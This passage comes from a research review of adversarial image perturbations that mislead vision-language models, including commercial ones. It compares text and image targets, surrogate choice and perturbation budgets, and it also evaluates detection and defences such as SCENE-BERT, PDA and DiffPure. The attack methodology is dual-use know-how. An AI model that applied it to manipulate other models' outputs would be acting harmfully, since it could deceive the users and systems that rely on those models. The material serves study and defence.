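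SADCA's success rate against TCL still varied widely with the surrogate model. It was 98.5% with ALBEF, 87.0% with CLIP using a vision transformer, and 55.5% with CLIP using a convolutional encoder.

### How much survives without control of the text?

Every retrieval result for SADCA comes from altering the captions as well as the images, and Li and colleagues do not report how well the altered images work alone. Their tests on large generative models also put an altered caption in the question.

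A captioning test gives better evidence because the victim model receives only the image. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on ALBEF and gave the perturbed images to BLIP, which had a CIDEr score of 133.3 on clean COCO photographs. Its score fell to 91.4 with SGA, 88.3 with DRA, 65.7 with SA-AET and 50.3 with SADCA. The newer attacks therefore produce better image perturbations, and their gains don't come only from changing words.

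This comparison leaves out the versions of SGA and SA-AET that use SIA and 50 steps, so it favours SADCA. The budget also matters. With a budget of 2, Lu and colleagues lowered BLIP's score only to 116.0 with SGA and 125.5 with Co-Attack.

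## Is text or an image the better guide against large generative models?

To make a model describe a photograph of a dog as a street market, an attacker has to move the photograph's features towards those of a market. The attacker can aim for the embedding of either a sentence about a market or a picture of one. Zhao and colleagues compared the two targets in 2023, and many later attacks on large generative models build on their result.

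### A sentence or a picture of it

Let f be the surrogate's vision encoder, g its text encoder, x′ the altered image and c the target sentence. The two objectives are:

- **Text target:** maximise f(x′) · g(c)
- **Image target:** maximise f(x′) · f(h(c))

Here h, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the sentence. Zhao and colleagues paired ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen COCO captions, generated an image from each caption with Stable Diffusion, and allowed a perturbation budget of 8.

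On the surrogate, the text target did far better than the image target. With CLIP ViT-B/32, clean photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 with their target sentences. The image target raised this to 0.302 and the text target to 0.570. The order was the same with the other four surrogates.

The order reversed on the victim models. The table shows the CLIP similarity between each victim model's answer and the target sentence, averaged over five text encoders, so a higher score means a stronger attack.

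| Victim | Clean image | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

On MiniGPT-4, the image target raised the score by 0.105 and the text target by only 0.026. Neither had much effect on LLaVA or on Img2Prompt, which turns the image into a text prompt for a language model. On UniDiffuser, the text target raised the score 85% as much as the image target did. UniDiffuser's encoder is CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the surrogates in the study, so a text target may come closer to matching an image target when the surrogate and victim share an encoder. For two other victims, BLIP's published text-target scores match BLIP-2's for all five text encoders, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

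### Why might the sentence transfer worse?

Zhao and colleagues think the text target overfits the surrogate. They also cite research suggesting that vision-language models may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which would make image-text similarity an unreliable guide.

The scores from the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32, fit the overfitting explanation. Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion had an average similarity of 0.313 with their sentences, while the text-guided images reached 0.570, much higher than actual pictures of what the sentences describe. There is no particular reason to expect other encoders to treat such unusual images the same way.

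The two targets can rank the same images differently. Suppose the sentence's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and the picture's is (0.30, 0.95, 0), so their similarity is 0.30. An altered image at (0.57, 0, 0.82) has a similarity of 0.57 with the sentence but only 0.17 with the picture. It therefore scores higher than the picture itself under the text objective, but lower under the image objective.

The main experiments don't test this account directly. One test would be to stop the text-guided attack once its similarity reached 0.31, the level of a real picture, and see whether the images transferred better. Another possible explanation is the extra detail in a picture, which specifies colours, shapes and layout that a sentence leaves open. This detail could help even if neither target overfitted.

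The attack worked better when a text-to-image model first turned the sentence into an image, the kind of input that every victim's vision encoder accepts. The sentence still determined the image's content, so the result doesn't show that language is a poor guide.

### Repeating the comparison

*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested both targets on six open models, again with a budget of 8. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the target sentence.

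| Victim | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (72 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 15.6% |

The image target did better on all six, by 9 to 33 points. Both targets did much better on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA than the 2023 scores suggest, probably because of the surrogates. Wang and colleagues adapted their settings to surrogates of the sizes these victims use, so the attacker may often have had an encoder close or identical to the victim's.

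The results are more mixed in *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024). On SmallCap, a small captioning model, the image target had a much higher success rate than the text target (47.1% against 22.1%). On ViECap, another captioning model, the image target again had the higher success rate (76.6% against 69.3%), but the text target produced answers slightly more similar to the target sentence. On two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, both targets scored below 4%.

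### Mixing images with captions

If each target has strengths, an attacker might do better by using both. Xie and colleagues represent an image by a mixture of its own embedding and that of its caption:

F = α · (image embedding) + (1 − α) · (caption embedding)

Their attack computes this mixture for the clean photograph, the generated target picture and the altered image, then moves the altered image's mixture towards the target's and away from the clean one's. At every step, a captioning model describes the altered image again, which updates the text part of its mixture. Because the captions consist of discrete words, no gradient flows through them to the pixels, and they can only change the direction in embedding space in which the attack tries to move the mixture.

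The researchers started with the image target, added one component at a time, and tested each version on UniDiffuser. The score is the similarity between the answer and the target sentence, multiplied by 100.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 40.2 |
| Image target | 70.0 |
| Captions mixed in | 71.3 |
| Caption updated at every step | 73.8 |
| Push away from the clean mixture | 75.2 |

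The captions and their updates added 3.8 points, compared with 29.8 for the image target alone. Even the 3.8-point gain is uncertain. The clean and image-target scores match those that Zhao and colleagues published for every text encoder, but Xie and colleagues first had GPT-4 shorten the target sentences, which may have made them easier targets.

The best weight for the text varied between victims. ViECap's score was highest when captions made up 90% of the mixture, and SmallCap's when they made up 30%. The main results use the best weight for each victim. A strict transfer attacker could not choose this weight, because finding it requires seeing the victim's answers. However, equal weights would have lowered the score by at most 1.7 points on the four victims in this test.

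The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B look like a larger advance. The reported targeted success rate is 14.5%, compared with 3.0% for the text target and 2.6% for the image target. But this score gives half a point for an answer that describes neither the photograph nor the target. Let S be the share of full successes and H the share that earned half a point. The paper's two success rates then give:

S + H/2 = 14.5% and S + H = 28.4%

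So H is 27.8% and S is only 0.6%. The attack made LLaVA give more wrong answers but almost never the chosen one.

Two re-tests support this reading. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Chain of Attack made LLaVA-1.5-7B produce the attacker's chosen output in 0.1% of cases and some wrong output in 18.6%. Wang and colleagues found much higher targeted success rates on the six models they attacked, but the plain image target worked better than Chain of Attack on five of them.

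### More surrogates, with some text

Li and colleagues' MPCAttack also mixes image and caption embeddings, giving captions a weight of 40%. It uses three kinds of surrogate: CLIP, in three sizes; InternVL3-1B, a small generative model that also writes the captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images without text. The attack joins all their features into one long vector and moves it towards the vector of a target photograph.

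Two of the baselines also aim for a target photograph. M-Attack uses several CLIP vision encoders and random crops of the image, and FOA-Attack also compares individual patches. The table gives targeted success rates averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B. MPCAttack's budget was 16, and each baseline kept its original settings.

| Attack | Chosen output |
|---|---|
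| Chain of Attack | 0.2% |
| M-Attack | 44.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 48.6% |
| M-Attack with MPCAttack's surrogates | 51.6% |
| FOA-Attack with MPCAttack's surrogates | 58.1% |
| MPCAttack | 63.3% |

About two-thirds of MPCAttack's lead over FOA-Attack came from adding surrogates. The paper doesn't make clear whether the versions with extra surrogates already used captions. If they did, the other 5 points came from the new way of optimising all the features together. If they didn't, those points came from the captions and the new optimisation combined.

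Li and colleagues varied the weight of the captions on these open models. The best setting combined image features with captions, without relying mainly on text. They show this only in a chart, but it is evidence that captions help somewhat.

The choice of surrogate again affected which victims the attack worked on. MPCAttack succeeded 88.7% of the time on InternVL3-8B, a larger version of one of its surrogates, and 32.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

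### Text as a map of the image

The simplest way to use text in an untargeted attack is to push the image away from a correct caption. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier attack of this kind and Attack-Bard, a feature distortion attack. The captioning test used a separate model to check whether the victim model's description of the attacked image could still reasonably fit the clean image.

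| Victim | Away from the caption | Away from the clean features |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.8% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| InternVL3 | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 53.3% |

The first three rows come from one CLIP surrogate, and the last three from a stronger set-up with three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied input. Using text instead of an image made little difference on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but text was ahead by 6 to 9 points on the commercial models. The comparison is rough because the two attacks may differ in other details. Still, text has no obvious disadvantage here, perhaps because an image can move away from a sentence without reaching the unusually high similarity that a text target rewards.

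Zhang and colleagues mainly use text to decide where to disturb the image. They argue that attacks transfer poorly because different models rely on different parts of an image. To check this, they compared the most important fifth of the patches for LLaVA with the most important fifth for CLIP ViT-L/14, LLaVA's own encoder. The overlap, measured as the patches in both sets divided by those in either, was 0.112, about the same as the 0.11 expected for two random fifths.

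A map of the patches that CLIP associates with a caption had a higher overlap, at 0.223. On SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, the caption-based map scored only slightly higher than CLIP's ordinary attention (0.164 against 0.156). The evidence that text finds more widely shared regions therefore comes mainly from LLaVA.

The Grounding-Driven Attack starts with an automatic caption and uses it in three ways:

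1. **Caption loss.** The attack pushes the whole image away from the caption, alongside an ordinary feature distortion loss.
2. **Noun regions.** It finds the patches that match each noun phrase and distorts their features further.
3. **Uneven budget.** It allows larger pixel changes in the areas that match the caption.

The ablation added these in turn to an attack with only the image loss. The last column gives results for VT-Attack, the strongest baseline on these three victims.

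| Victim | Image loss only | Caption loss added | Noun regions added | Uneven budget added | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 39.0% | 44.2% | 48.8% | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.0% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3 | 23.5% | 28.7% | 35.4% | 41.2% | 31.6% |

The first step is the clearest test of text as a guide in this group of attacks, because it changes only the loss. The gain was about 5 points on each of the three victim models, including two whose encoders differ from the surrogate.

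The last step is harder to credit to text because it also loosens the limit on pixel changes. The other attacks could not change any pixel by more than 8, but this step only has to keep the average change over the image within 8. For example, if every pixel may change by 1.6, an average of 6.4 per pixel is left to distribute. If all of that goes to a quarter of the image that matches the caption, each pixel there may change by 1.6 + 4 × 6.4 = 27.2.

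Without the uneven budget, the attack led VT-Attack by 2.8 points on LLaVA and 3.8 on InternVL3, and trailed it by 0.2 on Qwen2.5-VL. Most of its advantage disappears when both attacks have the same limit on each pixel. The paper reports that the attack's images look about as similar to the originals as those of other attacks, so the larger changes may not be more visible.

The exact wording of the captions hardly mattered. Replacing GPT-4o's captions with those of the much smaller BLIP-2 changed the success rate on LLaVA from 55.4% to 55.3%, and locating verbs as well as nouns lowered it to 54.3%. The attack seems to need only a rough list of the main objects. An object detector might supply the same map without a text encoder, but the ablations do not include a map made without text.

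### Transfer and queries

The attacks in this section compute the image without feedback from the victim, except when Chain of Attack chooses its weights. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that uses feedback. It starts from an image made with the image target, sends the victim many slightly altered copies, and estimates which changes bring the answer closer to the target sentence. The perturbation budget stayed at 8.

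| Victim | Image target, pure transfer | With queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.400 | 0.542 |

On the last three victim models, queries helped more than switching from a text target to an image target. The query-based attack also avoids the mismatch between image and text embeddings, because it compares two sentences, the model's answer and the target. But each update uses 100 queries, and a service could notice so many nearly identical images.

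### How well do the attacks transfer to commercial models?

In the tests on commercial models, the attackers computed the image using only public surrogates, without querying the victim model. The table gives the main results from three of the papers.

| Attack and budget | Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGHA-Attack, 8 | GPT-4o | 20% | 61% |
| SGHA-Attack, 8 | Gemini 2.0 | 8% | 37% |
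| SGHA-Attack, 8 | Claude 3.5 | 3% | 25% |
| SGHA-Attack, 16 | GPT-4o | 79% | 97% |
| SGHA-Attack, 16 | Gemini 2.0 | 67% | 89% |
| SGHA-Attack, 16 | Claude 3.5 | 26% | 67% |
| MPCAttack, 16 | GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% |
| MPCAttack, 16 | GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| MPCAttack, 16 | Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% |
| MPCAttack, 16 | Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% |
| Grounding-Driven Attack, average of 8 | GPT-4o | – | 80.0% |
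| Grounding-Driven Attack, average of 8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 66.8% |
| Grounding-Driven Attack, average of 8 | GPT-5.4 | – | 81.7% |

SGHA-Attack, from Wang and colleagues, uses both text and images as targets. It generates several images from the target sentence, keeps the five that match it best according to CLIP, and moves the attacked image towards a weighted mixture of them. It also aligns the attacked image's features with the sentence at the final layer and several earlier ones. The results come from only 100 image-text pairs, so small differences between success rates may be due to chance.

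Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 and taking 300 steps instead of 100 raised SGHA-Attack's targeted success on GPT-4o from 20% to 79%. The same change raised M-Attack, which uses no text, from 4% to 47%. SGHA-Attack's 32-point lead at the larger budget is too large to be chance, but it reflects the combined effect of the extra target pictures, the text and the earlier layers.

A single image target, the winner of the 2023 comparison, never produced the chosen output on the three commercial models at either budget. At a budget of 16, M-Attack produced it 47% of the time on GPT-4o, 45% on Gemini 2.0 and 7% on Claude 3.5. But the single image target beat M-Attack on all six open models. A test on open models whose encoders resemble the surrogate can therefore rank attacks wrongly for models whose encoders are unknown.

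Combining surrogates and varying the input had a much larger effect than text guidance did. With one surrogate, the Grounding-Driven Attack changed GPT-4o's description in 16.6% of cases and Gemini 2.0's in 12.4%. With three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied input, Zhang and colleagues raised these rates to 80.0% and 66.8%. In the ablation on open models, adding the caption loss gained about 5 points.

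### What counts as success?

The MPCAttack figures in the table come from tests on ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues had each victim model describe both the target photograph and the altered image, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success. They also tested Flickr30K, where people had written the reference captions. MPCAttack's targeted success rate there was 23.2% on GPT-4o, 24.8% on GPT-5, 15.5% on Claude 3.5 and 12.9% on Gemini 2.0.

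They suggest that the rates fell because each Flickr30K caption describes only some aspects of the picture. This would make targeted success harder but untargeted success easier, since even an accurate description could differ from the reference. The tables don't give the untargeted rate for clean images, which would show how often that happens.

On the same photographs, the universal perturbation from *X-Transfer Attacks* averaged a 46.9% untargeted success rate across the four commercial models. MPCAttack averaged 54.9%. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which compute a new perturbation for each image, scored about 36%.

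Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on eight models with questions about text in images. Its average success rate was 64.5%, but the rate for clean images was already 41.4%. They also gave GPT-4.1 100 altered chest X-rays and asked it to choose one of four diagnoses for each. It misdiagnosed 61% of them, but the researchers don't report how often it misdiagnosed the clean ones.

### Newer models

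*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer commercial models with O-Attack, which aims for both a target photograph and several automatic captions of it. The table compares its targeted-attack rates with those of M-Attack, using the same three CLIP surrogates for both.

| Victim | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
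| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

M-Attack was not the strongest baseline, so Nie and colleagues' advance is smaller than it appears from the table. They report a lead of 11.6 points over the best earlier method on the ten models, so that method's average success rate must have been about 65.5%.

O-Attack attributes the poor transfer of earlier attacks to their matching images with text only at the surrogate's final layer, where CLIP's training aligns the two. It examines other layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. CKA can compare models that use different coordinates. For example, if one model's features are a rotated copy of another's, CKA gives the maximum score of 1, even though the individual entries differ.

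Image and text features for 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions were similar across several of CLIP's late layers. Some earlier pairs of layers matched at least as well as the final pair. The same was true between CLIP and the vision encoders of some victim models, such as InternVL-3.5. O-Attack therefore aligns the image with its target at several late layers and favours perturbations that work equally well on all the surrogates.

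This suggests that text targets may be weak partly because of where the attack applies them. But similar arrangements of clean images don't guarantee that a perturbation will have a similar effect, and O-Attack also changes how it samples and combines surrogates. Its headline rates come from comparing complete attacks, so they don't show how much the captions contribute.

It is hard to tell whether commercial models are becoming more resistant. M-Attack's targeted success rate on Claude 3.5 was 3.5% in one study and 7% in another, while Nie and colleagues report 42.8% on Claude 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 67.6% on GPT-5 to 29.1% on GPT-5.4. The studies may have used different images and ways of judging success, so neither change is reliable evidence of a trend. Developers have also released newer models since these tests.

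Asking a model to reason longer did not reliably protect it from O-Attack and sometimes made the attack's effect stronger. This makes sense if the error is already in the visual features.

Cleaning the image before the model receives it works better. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with much of the perturbation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DiffPure reduced the Grounding-Driven Attack's average success rate over eight models from 43.3% to 25.8%, while JPEG compression reduced the rate to 29.4%. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered MPCAttack's targeted success rate on open models from 63.3% to 38.5% and M-Attack's from 44.1% to 15.1%.

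## Can language and scene context also protect a model?

Attackers have used captions, prompts and knowledge of which objects appear together to mislead models, and defenders can use the same resources. They can check whether the objects a detector labels usually appear together in photographs. They can also ask a generative model the same question in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

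### Checking whether labels fit the scene

Context-consistency checking assumes that an attack changes one object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If a detector reports a speed-limit sign beside a zebra crossing and a street nameplate, the check raises an alarm because the sign is out of place. The simplest version, which Cai and colleagues attacked, rejects any pair of labels that never appeared together in the training data.

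Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a more detailed check, called SCEME, in *Connecting the Dots*. It works inside Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each one. SCEME combines a region's features with a record of how nearby regions, other objects, the background and the whole scene influence them. For each class, a network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild these combined features from clean photographs. If the detector labels a perturbed stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the autoencoder for speed-limit signs rebuilds the features badly, and the large error triggers the alarm.

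The usual score for such checks is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against attacks that gave an object the wrong label, SCEME scored 0.938 on VOC and 0.959 on COCO. A simpler method using a graph of which objects occur together scored 0.675 and 0.605.

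Most of SCEME's advantage came from the region's own features rather than its explicit record of context. With those features alone, it scored 0.866 and 0.901. They contain some context, because the detector's deep layers cover most of the image, but they also describe how the object looks, and a speed-limit label on something that looks like a stop sign is suspicious in any scene.

### How SCENE-BERT turns a scene into a sentence

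SCEME uses Faster R-CNN's internal features, so it needs retraining whenever that network changes, and it does not work with single-stage detectors such as YOLO. The same group removed this dependence in Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*. Their check, SCENE-BERT, needs only the detector's list of labels and boxes:

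1. Divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and number the cells.
2. Write one "word" for each object, made up of its class and the cell that contains the centre of its box.
3. Sort the words by cell number to form a sentence.
4. Mask one word, let a language model predict it from the others, and record the model's confidence in the word the detector reported.
5. Repeat this for every word and keep the lowest confidence as the image's score. A score below a threshold triggers the alarm.

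The language model is a version of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. Yin and colleagues trained it on sentences made from the correct labels of VOC and COCO photographs. With nine cells, VOC's 20 classes give a vocabulary of 180 words, and COCO's 80 classes give 720.

Suppose a street photograph shows a traffic light in cell 1, a bus in cell 5 and a person in cell 9. An attacker changes the label of the bus. With invented confidences, the scores might be:

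| Label in cell 5 | Traffic light | Cell 5 label | Person | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus (correct) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Car | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Sofa | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.05, "sofa" triggers the alarm but "car" does not. The wrong label "car" scores higher than the correct label "bus" because cars are more common in streets. The label "sofa" also lowers the confidence in the traffic light, which the attacker did not change. The check can sometimes use this side effect to detect a hidden object, whose word is missing from the sentence.

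In a test, SCENE-BERT caught a horse relabelled as a dining table, which SCEME had missed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SCENE-BERT cannot catch changes such as a bus relabelled as a car.

They tested it on attacks with a budget of 10 that made the detector mislabel an object, miss one or report one that was not there. The table gives the AUC with Faster R-CNN as the detector. Feature squeezing, the baseline that does not use context, compares the detector's output before and after coarsening the colours and smoothing the image.

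| Dataset | Check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| COCO | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT performed nearly as well as SCEME except at detecting hidden objects, and it did about as well with YOLO without retraining. On COCO, it was barely better than chance at detecting hidden objects. COCO photographs contain 7.7 objects on average, so a scene with one object missing usually still makes sense. The test left out photographs with a single object, where the check has no other words to work from.

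SCENE-BERT makes little use of natural language. Its sentences come from scene labels and its words are made up, so it can't use information about buses and sofas from ordinary text. It works more like a co-occurrence matrix that can handle several objects at once, along with their positions. Ignoring the positions lowered the AUC for all three kinds of attack.

### Plausible errors and false alarms

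A plausibility check can only catch implausible errors. An attack that produced believable combinations of labels, which GAMA's context score is meant to reward, would have a good chance of passing. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can fail against attackers who anticipate them.

Yin and colleagues argue that plausible errors do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it. That is reasonable for buses and cars, but misreading the number on a speed-limit sign would also fit the scene and could be dangerous.

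Unusual but real scenes cause the opposite problem. If someone leaves a real sofa in the street, the detector may produce the same sentence as in the last row of the example. The sentence would get the same score, so no threshold can separate the real sofa from the attack. Unusual scenes may also be the ones where a correct label matters most, such as a horse on a motorway.

SCEME can also raise a false alarm when a nearby object is attacked. In one photograph, an attack on a horse made it flag an untouched person, although Li and colleagues say this was rare. They also measured the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms on 1,000 perturbed stop signs. SCEME caught 54% of them with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions, 74% at 1% and 89% at 5%. A detector proposes many regions, so at the 1% setting, a photograph with 100 clean regions would average one false alarm.

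Co-occurrence is therefore more useful as one warning sign among several than as the only defence. When it raises an alarm, the system could send the image to a second detector or a person instead of rejecting it.

### Adding context to the question

With a generative model, the defender can also change the text that accompanies the image. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They had made the adversarial images with text guidance, using the victim models' own vision encoders to perturb each image away from labels such as "a photo of a sheep".

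They then asked each model to name the main object, and added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the question. At an attack budget of 8, the description raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked COCO photographs from 48% to 74% and BLIP-2's from 29% to 88%.

These gains do not mean that the models recognized the images better. When Cui and colleagues raised the budget to about 51, BLIP-2's accuracy with the description rose to 95%, although its encoder alone was now almost always wrong. They suggest that BLIP-2 ignored the image and took its answer from the description. A defender also would not normally know the correct description.

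A more practical method, query decomposition, asks the model a separate question about each of 20 candidate objects, including a description of the object, and picks the one with the highest confidence. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked images from 48% to 65% on COCO and from 10% to 59% on ImageNet. But it also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 28% to 91%, so much of the gain did not come from countering the attack. The 20 candidates always included the correct object, while the ordinary test seems to have used the full list of classes, which is harder.

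### PDA: rewording and splitting the question

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, developed this idea into a defence that needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Its name stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

1. A language model rewrites the user's question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions about single visible facts.
3. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions about the image.
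4. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a majority vote.

In one example, an attack made the model choose "jeans" over "t-shirt" as the most prominent object. PDA used questions about prominence, the part of the body and the type of garment, and the vote restored "t-shirt".

Xu and colleagues compared PDA with FARE and with TeCoA, another hardened version of CLIP's encoder. They also tested SemanticSmooth, a method for language models. In this comparison, it takes a vote over ten paraphrases without splitting the question. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 2. ImageNet-D is a set of synthetic pictures of objects.

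| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| SemanticSmooth (paraphrases) | 85.0% | 45.2% | 63.8% | 27.6% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

PDA had the highest accuracy in every column. The robust encoders outperformed PDA on attacked captions and, with the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, on attacked ImageNet-D images, where FARE scored 62.5% and PDA 56.6%.

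PDA took 15.5 seconds per image on ImageNet-D, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. The fastest version, which asks five logically equivalent questions without splitting them and counts the votes, took 5.5 seconds. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it matched the full method on attacked ImageNet-D images (57.0%) but reached only 58.4% on VQAv2.

### How much of PDA's gain comes from text?

Simple changes to the image worked nearly as well as PDA. These are the accuracies under the same attack:

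| Defence | VQAv2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| JPEG compression | 68% | 51% |
| Random image augmentation | 70% | 55% |
| PDA | 75% | 57% |
| Random augmentation and PDA | 80% | 67% |

Random augmentation alone gained 25 points on VQAv2, compared with 30 for PDA, and 30 points on ImageNet-D, compared with 32 for PDA. Adding PDA to random augmentation gained another 10 to 12 points. On VQAv2 this looks like real protection, because PDA barely changed clean accuracy there. On ImageNet-D, PDA raised clean accuracy by 13 points, which could explain the entire additional gain.

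In SemanticSmooth's results, light paraphrasing gives almost no protection. The benefit seems to come from asking different questions and from the language model that combines the answers. That model has also learned which answers are generally plausible, and the main experiments do not measure how well it does without answers from the image.

The attack may also have been too easy to resist. It fitted each perturbation to the original question, and CroPA's results show that such perturbations often fail when the question changes. Xu and colleagues did not test PDA against CroPA, though it would have been an obvious choice. Their attack was also fairly weak, since undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of VQAv2 questions correctly at a budget of 8. In tests by Malik and colleagues on a different sample, a CLIP-based LLaVA scored 26% under a standard attack with the same budget and 0% under a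 stronger one.

Xu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which average the loss over many paraphrases or decompositions so that the image works against all of them. PDA's VQAv2 accuracy fell from 75% to 72% when the attack averaged over paraphrases and to 70% when it averaged over decompositions. Averaging over both should have matched the defence best, but it only lowered accuracy to 74%. The joint attack may not have been well optimised, so the results are encouraging but don't establish that PDA would withstand a determined attacker.

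They also tested three transfer attacks, including Cui and colleagues' text-guided method and the attack by Zhao and colleagues. PDA improved accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, partly because the attacks did little damage. On ImageNet-D, undefended accuracy under attack was 56% to 61%, close to the 62.5% on clean images. PDA scored 61% to 64% under attack, well below its clean score of 75.8%, so these attacks seem to have removed most of its advantage on that dataset.

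PDA raised VQAv2 accuracy by 6 to 10 points on images made with LLaVA and transferred to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Without scores for the same models on clean images, it is unclear how much of this gain was protection and how much was general improvement.

### Other defences that use text

Warning the model about adversarial images does not help much. Malik and colleagues told LLaVA in the prompt that the image might be adversarial or that it certainly was, and also tried adding random text. Against a stronger attack, these prompts brought only marginal gains unless the model already had a robust encoder, although earlier research had found such prompts useful. Adding random noise to the image worked much better, even when the attacker averaged over such noise, but Malik and colleagues say this does not protect against fully informed white-box attackers.

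A question can also help detect an adversarial image. *PIP* (2024) asks the model one simple question unrelated to the picture, then uses a linear classifier on the model's attention to decide whether the image is adversarial. Training the classifier requires clean and attacked images, but the model stays unchanged.

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP with learned prompts. For each image, it tunes the prompt to make CLIP's predictions on varied copies of that image more confident, then gives more weight to the copies that seem reliable. This needs no labelled data, but it adds computation for every image.

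The main doubt about test-time defences is whether they work against an attacker who knows about them. Researchers commonly compute the attack on the unprotected model, a practice that *Beyond False Stability* (2026) explains and follows. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *ReACT-CLIP*, that existing training-free defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks strengthen.

Text-based defences also have to compete with image processing that uses no text. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, smooth the image slightly and then shift, rotate or scale it, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the encoder's patches. They compared this with R-LLaVA-G, a robustly trained LLaVA, and DPS, which corrects the model's responses. The scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets:

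| Defence for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Clean | Attacked, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 16.2 |
| DPS | 73.3 | 16.2 |
| R-LLaVA-G | 65.9 | 45.1 |
| SmoothShift | 79.0 | 70.1 |

DPS lowered the clean score and gave no protection. SmoothShift kept most of the model's performance, but the attack did not take the defense into account. Chen and colleagues report that SmoothShift still improves on the undefended model when the attack accounts for it.

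### Comparison with robust training

Robust training changes the model's weights, so its protection does not depend on hiding an extra step from the attacker. It requires retraining and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In the 2026 study of robust encoders, FARE lowered LLaVA's average clean caption score from 100.3 to 87.6, and its accuracy on questions about text in images from 42.9% to 31.0%. Under the strongest attack, with a budget of 8, the caption score was 13.0 with FARE and 1.1 with standard CLIP.

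Language can improve this trade-off if it is part of the training. Another encoder in that study, AdvXLCLIP-L, was trained adversarially on a very large collection of web images and their captions. It scored 96.1 on clean images and 41.6 under the same attack. The gain can't be credited to captions alone, because the encoder also benefited from adversarial training at that scale, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with it.

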